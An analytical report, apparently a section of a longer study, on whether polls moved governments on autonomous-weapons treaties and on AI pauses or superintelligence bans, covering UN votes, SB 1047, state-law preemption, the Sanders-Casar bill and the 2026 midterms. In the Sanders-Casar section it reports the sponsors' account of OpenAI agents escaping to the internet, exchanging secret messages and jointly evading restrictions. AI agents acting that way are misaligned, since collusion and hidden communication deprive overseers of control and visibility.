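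It depends heavily on a few countries, though. Without India and Israel, the average for treaty opponents rises to 58% and the gap falls to about 6 points. Turkey isn't on the list, but Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, reports that it does not support new international law on the weapons. Moving Turkey to the other group as well shrinks the gap to 3 points:

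$$\frac{1021}{16} - \frac{486}{8} = 63.8 - 60.8 = 3.0$$

(Each numerator is the sum of the national percentages in that group.) Whatever remains may not be due to public pressure. Indians and Israelis live near armed conflict, which may make both them and their governments keener on new weapons.

Changes over time are even less encouraging for campaigners. Opposition rose in Israel from 41% to 53% by the winter of 2020–21, and in the United States it rose in each of the three Ipsos surveys. Both governments later hardened their positions. Between 2024 and 2025, Israel moved from abstaining to voting against, and the United States moved from voting for to voting against. In France, opposition fell from 59% to 47%, yet its government joined the statement of September 2025.

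### Weapons, threats and alliances

Military programmes predict government positions far better than public opinion does. Human Rights Watch has named China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States as heavy investors in autonomous weapons, and Australia and Turkey as smaller ones. Human Rights Watch (2024) added India. The 2018 Ipsos survey covered all nine countries. Seven are on the list of treaty opponents, Turkey argues against new law, and China wants a ban that, according to Hoppenbrouwers, would exclude the weapons armies are likely to use. Of the other 17 countries surveyed, only Japan and Poland oppose a treaty.

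A government that values the weapons will tend both to build them and to resist a ban, so this isn't quite an independent explanation. Many countries missing from those lists also invest in military AI. Still, opposition of 74% in South Korea and 78% in Turkey, among the highest Ipsos found anywhere, did not outweigh either country's arms programme.

A threatening neighbour could explain why a government wants the programme. Hoppenbrouwers, writing for the Arms Control Association, a US non-profit, found that countries' positions across Africa, Asia and Latin America depended more on their security situation than on their membership of the Global South. Brazil and Mexico are far from likely battlefields and criticise the weapons freely. Turkey is close to several wars and has pointed to possible benefits of AI in military decisions. Pakistan supports legal restrictions but is also funding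 military AI, because it wants to match India if there is no treaty. India has called a treaty "premature" and worries about a technology gap between states.

Russia's neighbours seem to fit this pattern too, though less clearly. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 resolution in committee, but all five abstained on the 2024 resolution in the full Assembly, as did Ukraine. That could reflect the fear of Russia that has led several European states to leave the landmine treaty, a trend ThePrint mentions as background to the talks. But of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025, though the war continued. The 2024 resolution had set up new consultations outside the CCW and the 2025 one did not, so some of these governments may have objected more to the change of forum than to the subject.

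Alliances explain governments' positions less well than one might expect. NATO includes Britain, Poland and the United States on one side and Belgium, Germany and Norway on the other. When the United States switched to voting against the resolution in 2025, none of its NATO allies joined it. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the same switch on a separate resolution about military AI. The US delegation said that resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, and Klare connects this objection with President Trump's aim of dominance in AI. The change of president is a far more plausible cause than a change in public opinion, which had been moving in the opposite direction when Ipsos last measured it.

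### Diplomats and wars

Diplomacy accounts for much of the growth in support. Costa Rica, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria hosted conferences between February 2023 and May 2024, and several of these ended in a joint call for binding rules. Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) presents the conferences as steps towards a treaty. Hoppenbrouwers suggests that such regional declarations make it harder for a government to back out later if its security situation changes.

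Governments often changed position in groups, and some did so without a Campaign poll of their own citizens. At a single CCW session in March 2026, 26 countries declared for the first time that they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text, some of them through a joint statement by the African Group. The Campaign had never published polls for most African countries. Human Rights Watch named Jordan and Namibia as the two new supporters of a ban in 2019, and neither was in an Ipsos or YouGov survey. Even so, the Campaign may well deserve credit for some of these decisions, since its members lobby governments in dozens of countries.

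Recent wars have given governments reasons both to support a treaty and to resist one. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports that the growing use of autonomous weapons in conflicts from Ukraine to Lebanon prompted calls for a treaty. The Campaign made the same case before the Review Conference, citing Ukraine's battlefields and reports linking military AI to civilian harm in Gaza and Iran. But armies have also learnt how useful the weapons are. Hoppenbrouwers warned in 2024 that countries near conflict zones might become more accepting of autonomous weapons as their rivals bought them. The wars probably strengthened the convictions of governments on both sides, which would help explain why support for negotiations grew so quickly in 2026 but no negotiations began.

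### The nuclear ban as a comparison

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons similarly commissioned YouGov polls in NATO countries, including Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and publicised majorities in favour of joining the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. According to United Nations records, 95 states had signed the treaty and 74 had become parties by 10 October 2025, but none of them was a NATO member.

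Joining would be very difficult for those four governments because American nuclear bombs are stationed on their territory and NATO's defence plans rely on nuclear deterrence. Supporting talks on autonomous weapons is much easier for them, because the outcome is years away and they can still influence it. Polls for both campaigns found majorities for a ban in all four countries, but their governments moved only on autonomous weapons. This suggests that public opposition can make an easy decision slightly easier, but has little effect on a commitment that a government considers vital to its security.

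The nuclear treaty also shows the limits of what a majority of states can achieve alone. Its supporters negotiated it through the General Assembly, where the nuclear powers had no veto, and none of those powers has joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could set a standard and perhaps stigmatise the weapons, but it would bind only the states that accepted it.

### An American majority for human judgement

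The most recent American poll on the subject came out during a dispute over military AI. In early March 2026, the Pentagon barred the use of Anthropic's AI model because the company would not allow it to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that lobbies for AI safeguards, hired the polling firm Morning Consult to survey 2,200 US adults between 6 and 8 March. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% agreed that people should apply "meaningful human judgment" to decisions about lethal force and not leave them "entirely to AI systems".

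The result is higher than the 55% of Americans who told Ipsos in the winter of 2020–21 that they opposed autonomous weapons, but it came from an easier question. Few people would want to leave killing *entirely* to a computer, and respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the figure further. Someone could also accept a weapon that picks its own targets as long as an officer decides when to launch it. The group's president, Brad Carson, nevertheless presented the poll as overwhelming support for mandatory human oversight of autonomous weapons. Carson was not a neutral interpreter, since he had signed a letter the week before asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

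Eight months later the US government had not softened its position in Geneva. It argued for voluntary norms and helped to weaken the negotiating mandate. Eight months is a short time for a poll to change policy, and the government's position is also closer to the majority's than it looks. The United States has long maintained that existing laws of war and its own national measures are enough to govern the weapons. An official could agree with the 75% about human judgement and still see no need for a treaty.

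## Has majority support for a pause or ban moved governments on superintelligence?

Neither the United States nor Britain has paused AI development or banned superintelligence, although polls in both countries have found majority support for doing so. Polls may have helped campaigners in 2025, when Congress rejected a plan to block state AI laws. Company lobbying, competition with China or an alarming incident explains most other government decisions at least as well as public opinion does.

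### Do lawmakers act on polls?

Political scientists have tested whether showing lawmakers a poll changes their behaviour. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson report the most encouraging result for campaigners in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). In summer 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

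Later field experiments had a very different outcome. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' views, based on a large 2016 survey. Only 11% looked, despite extensive outreach. Those who did were later no more accurate than the others at estimating their constituents' views.

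Politicians have something to learn from polls. In 2014, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state-level politicians to estimate local opinion on nine issues. They reported in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018) that politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. One likely reason is that Republican citizens contacted legislators more often than other people did.

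Butler and Nickerson measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured knowledge. A legislator could be swayed by a poll and later forget the numbers. The New Mexico legislators also received one local result on a decision they were about to make. They are unpaid and have few staff, so most probably had no polling of their own. The dashboard took more effort to use and covered prominent issues on which many politicians already had firm positions.

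AI is more like the New Mexico case in that many politicians haven't settled their views. But campaigners' polls rarely include local figures. ControlAI's poll of January 2025 had 2,344 respondents across 650 British constituencies, an average of fewer than four in each. None of the experiments tested a national poll published by a campaign, which lawmakers have more reason to distrust than one from academics.

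### California's vetoed safety bill

Polls on SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models, were favourable or unfavourable depending on who described the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention these polls in his veto message of September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

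OpenAI, Google and Meta had lobbied hard against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Elon Musk and more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies supported it. Still, the governor had a strong reason to refuse because he worried about driving companies away, and two contradictory polls gave him little reason to sign.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Public support for regulation may have made this easier, but a more direct explanation is that a group of experts Newsom had convened after the veto recommended a similar approach. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that in September 2026 Newsom also ordered faster implementation of a California law on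 independent oversight of AI companies, but none of these measures pauses AI development.

### The fight over state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Senate Republicans softened the provision to try to win over wavering colleagues. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

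Opponents had several polls to show senators. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and YouGov surveyed 763 people who voted in 2024. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that 55% opposed the provision and 18% supported it. The institute thought Americans were unaware of the provision when the House passed it, so many respondents probably formed an opinion on the spot.

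Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, led 77 organisations in opposing the provision and published a poll of 1,022 voters. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 50% of Republicans opposed the provision and 31% supported it. Among all voters, 52% said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already disliked the bill could give the same answer.

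This is the most promising case for the influence of polls. The public clearly leaned against the provision, the surveys arrived while senators were deciding, and about 62% of the Republicans who took a side in Common Sense Media's poll disagreed with their party's plan. But senators also faced other pressure to reject it. Seventeen Republican governors and forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the provision because it would have taken power from their states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, first negotiated a compromise and then led the effort to remove the provision. She appealed to voters' concerns but didn't rely on a poll, arguing that states needed to be able to protect children and artists until Congress acted.

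The vote was also too lopsided to compare senators. Even Ted Cruz, the plan's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Cruz soon proposed letting AI companies bypass some federal rules. Demand Progress, a campaign group that had fought the moratorium, responded with a release, *Instead of Listening to Americans*, that cited four polls. Those polls had evidently not changed Cruz's general approach.

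Republican leaders tried again that November through the annual defence bill. Another poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies found 57% opposed and 19% in favour, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). Congress again left the proposal out. In December, Trump pursued part of it without Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

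Winning these fights preserved existing state laws and states' ability to pass new ones, but it created no new restriction on superintelligence. Stopping a proposal is also usually easier than passing one, because opponents need to block it at only one stage of the legislative process.

### A voluntary framework in Washington

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in an AI Policy Institute poll that month, 65% of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review.

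In practice the government was much less hands-off. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, Lawfare reports, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. The AI Policy Institute finished interviewing for its poll only the day before Anthropic's withdrawal, so the poll can't have been the cause. Security worries are a better explanation. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

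Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was well ahead of China. In a 2024 poll that TIME published, large majorities of voters in both parties had rejected a similar argument, preferring a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. There is no sign that the poll changed Trump's mind, and he doesn't claim to be following public opinion on AI.

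By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also calling for greater government oversight, and Cappelletti notes that Trump's resistance put him at odds with them. Industry donors still had other aims. Leading the Future, a network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and supported candidates from both parties, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

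### ControlAI and the British parliament

ControlAI has won over more than a hundred British parliamentarians, but its polls were only one part of the effort. Leticia García Martínez, who worked on the campaign, wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that few of the parliamentarians she met were up to date on the subject. If so, an hour's explanation probably influenced them more than poll results did. The polls were available to every MP, but ControlAI also briefed particular parliamentarians and asked them for a signature.

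The statement that MPs signed cites warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders, but doesn't mention polls. Members of the House of Lords, who have no constituents to answer to, also signed it. An MP may still find it easier to sign after learning that most voters agree, but there is no way to tell from the public record how often that happened.

The UK government moved away from regulating AI soon after the January 2025 poll. Labour had promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto, before ControlAI commissioned that poll. In February 2025 the Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* reported that ministers had put off the planned bill and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers also opposed Alex Sobel's bill in September 2026. ControlAI has therefore changed individual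 legislators' positions far more than government policy.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The strongest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main terms:

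- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and the ban would be permanent.
- Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place.
- The department would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
- Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution.
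- The United States would seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

After the pause, companies would submit their plans before development and need approval before releasing a system to the public. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

The bill defines superintelligence unusually broadly. The definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A machine that only matched people would qualify, so the ban seems closer to one on the "expert-level AI" in the Future of Life Institute's poll. Far fewer Americans in that poll wanted a permanent halt to expert-level AI than to superhuman AI. According to Roll Call, the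 bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. The ban might cover some existing models, depending on how the department interpreted those words.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors argued mainly from recent events. They described more than a thousand OpenAI agents that had reached the internet on their own, exchanged secret messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. They also quoted earlier promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or delay work if safety could not keep up. Sanders said that the American people "must determine that future" but cited no survey results.

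BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that Sanders also cited the 97% figure in an appeal to Congress. That figure comes from a question about whether AI safety and security should be subject to rules, which people could support without wanting a pause. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which some Democrats publicly rejected as "China First" and "idiocy". Walker suggests that the September bill shows Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy. Polls may well have contributed to that belief, although his earlier bill makes a sudden change of mind in September unlikely.

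### The 68% poll

Data for Progress, a progressive think tank and polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal and published the results on 9 September. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

The Common Dreams report names no client, so it is unclear whether anyone commissioned the survey or Data for Progress paid for it. It also paraphrases the question, which apparently asked about temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence as a single proposal. A voter who liked the pause but had doubts about a permanent ban had to accept or reject both. The result can't show how many people supported each part, or whether they would have accepted the bill's broad definition and prison sentences.

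Respondents also don't seem to have been offered a milder bill, though one was available. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their proposal, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, put forward the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams describes it as directing a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. Congress would learn much more about voters' priorities from a poll that compared these two bills with a third offering mandatory safety standards.

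Public support did little for the bill's prospects. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Cappelletti wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. It seems to have had no hearing or vote by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

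Broad support for some kind of action did not turn into support for this bill. Some people who worry about superintelligence wanted something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Casar acknowledged that critics, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

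### Salience in the 2026 midterms

Lawmakers would find it harder to ignore a popular bill if voters punished candidates for their positions on AI. Polls on the November elections give very different impressions of how much AI mattered, mostly because pollsters asked different questions.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | The one issue voters most wanted candidates to discuss, in their own words | Economic issues 29%; AI not among the answers given by at least 4% |
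| Punchbowl News, spring 2026 | Senior congressional staff's guesses at voters' top three issues | Cost of living 93%; AI or data centres 6% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's votes | AI 1%, the lowest of the options |
| CBS News exit polls, November 2026 | Whether data centres were a major factor | More than half of voters said yes |

The CBS question lets people call many issues a major factor, just as other polls let respondents approve several approaches to AI at once. Questions that ask for a single priority show how an issue ranks against others, and AI ranked far behind on that measure. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) puts the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the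 top of Gallup's list.

Broockman and Skovron's research shows that politicians often misjudge what voters want, but the congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) seem to have judged fairly well how little AI would count in November. A poll showing that two-thirds of voters support a ban wouldn't change that judgment, because it doesn't measure how much the issue affects their votes.

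Voters were much more willing to act against data centres near their homes. Local ballots on 3 November included 41 measures related to data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction, Mills reports. Activists choose where to force such votes, so the towns involved were probably more hostile to data centres than average. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities nationally against having one built in their community.

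These votes are weak evidence about superintelligence, because a town can refuse a data centre without caring who builds superintelligence or where. People objected to electricity bills, water use and noise, and in focus groups some described data centres as "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued that wider anxiety about AI also influenced people's views of the buildings.

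Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence in late September 2026, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The suggestion that these attitudes could decide control of Congress goes beyond the published figures, which don't show how many people would switch candidates over the issue.

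Campaigners had already made similar predictions. Public Citizen's collection of polls includes a January 2024 survey in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI because of its risks. The question made AI the main difference between the candidates. In a real election, voters who want AI regulation may also vote based on party, the economy or their opinion of the president.

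Individual candidates have had mixed results. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democrats, thought both had responded to public resistance, but said he had not seen their internal polling. In Michigan, William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for the House partly by campaigning on fears about data centres, and later called for a pause on AI development. That suggests the issue can help in a primary, where committed activists are a larger share of voters.

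In the general election, most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, according to CBS News. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The issue may have won Democrats some votes, or people who disliked Trump may have been more likely to dislike data centres. None of these figures isolates the effect of a candidate's position on superintelligence, and too few candidates campaigned mainly on a ban for the election results to show it.

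### Regulation without a ban

Politicians have increasingly adopted the kind of middle-ground policy that is most popular in polls that offer one. Newsom accepted transparency rules after rejecting SB 1047, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled theirs. Both governors are possible presidential candidates in 2028. AI drove few votes, but Cygnal's poll helps explain why they might take it up. Voters asked which industries Democrats should crack down on put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies, so promising to regulate AI companies is fairly safe even if it wins few votes by itself.

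A pause or ban is a much bigger step for a government than regulation. It would stop work that investors are paying for and that Trump considers essential to beating China, and public support for it falls when polls also offer regulation as an option. Public Citizen blurs this difference in its memo by telling lawmakers that voters support "aggressive regulation or prohibition". A legislator who backs mandatory safety tests but votes against a ban can reasonably claim to have followed most of the polls in that memo.

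That balance could change if AI becomes a higher priority for voters. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. Sanders is already trying to make superintelligence part of the next presidential race. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives want potential candidates to treat a ban as a top priority. A contested primary would show more clearly than the midterms whether supporting a ban wins votes.
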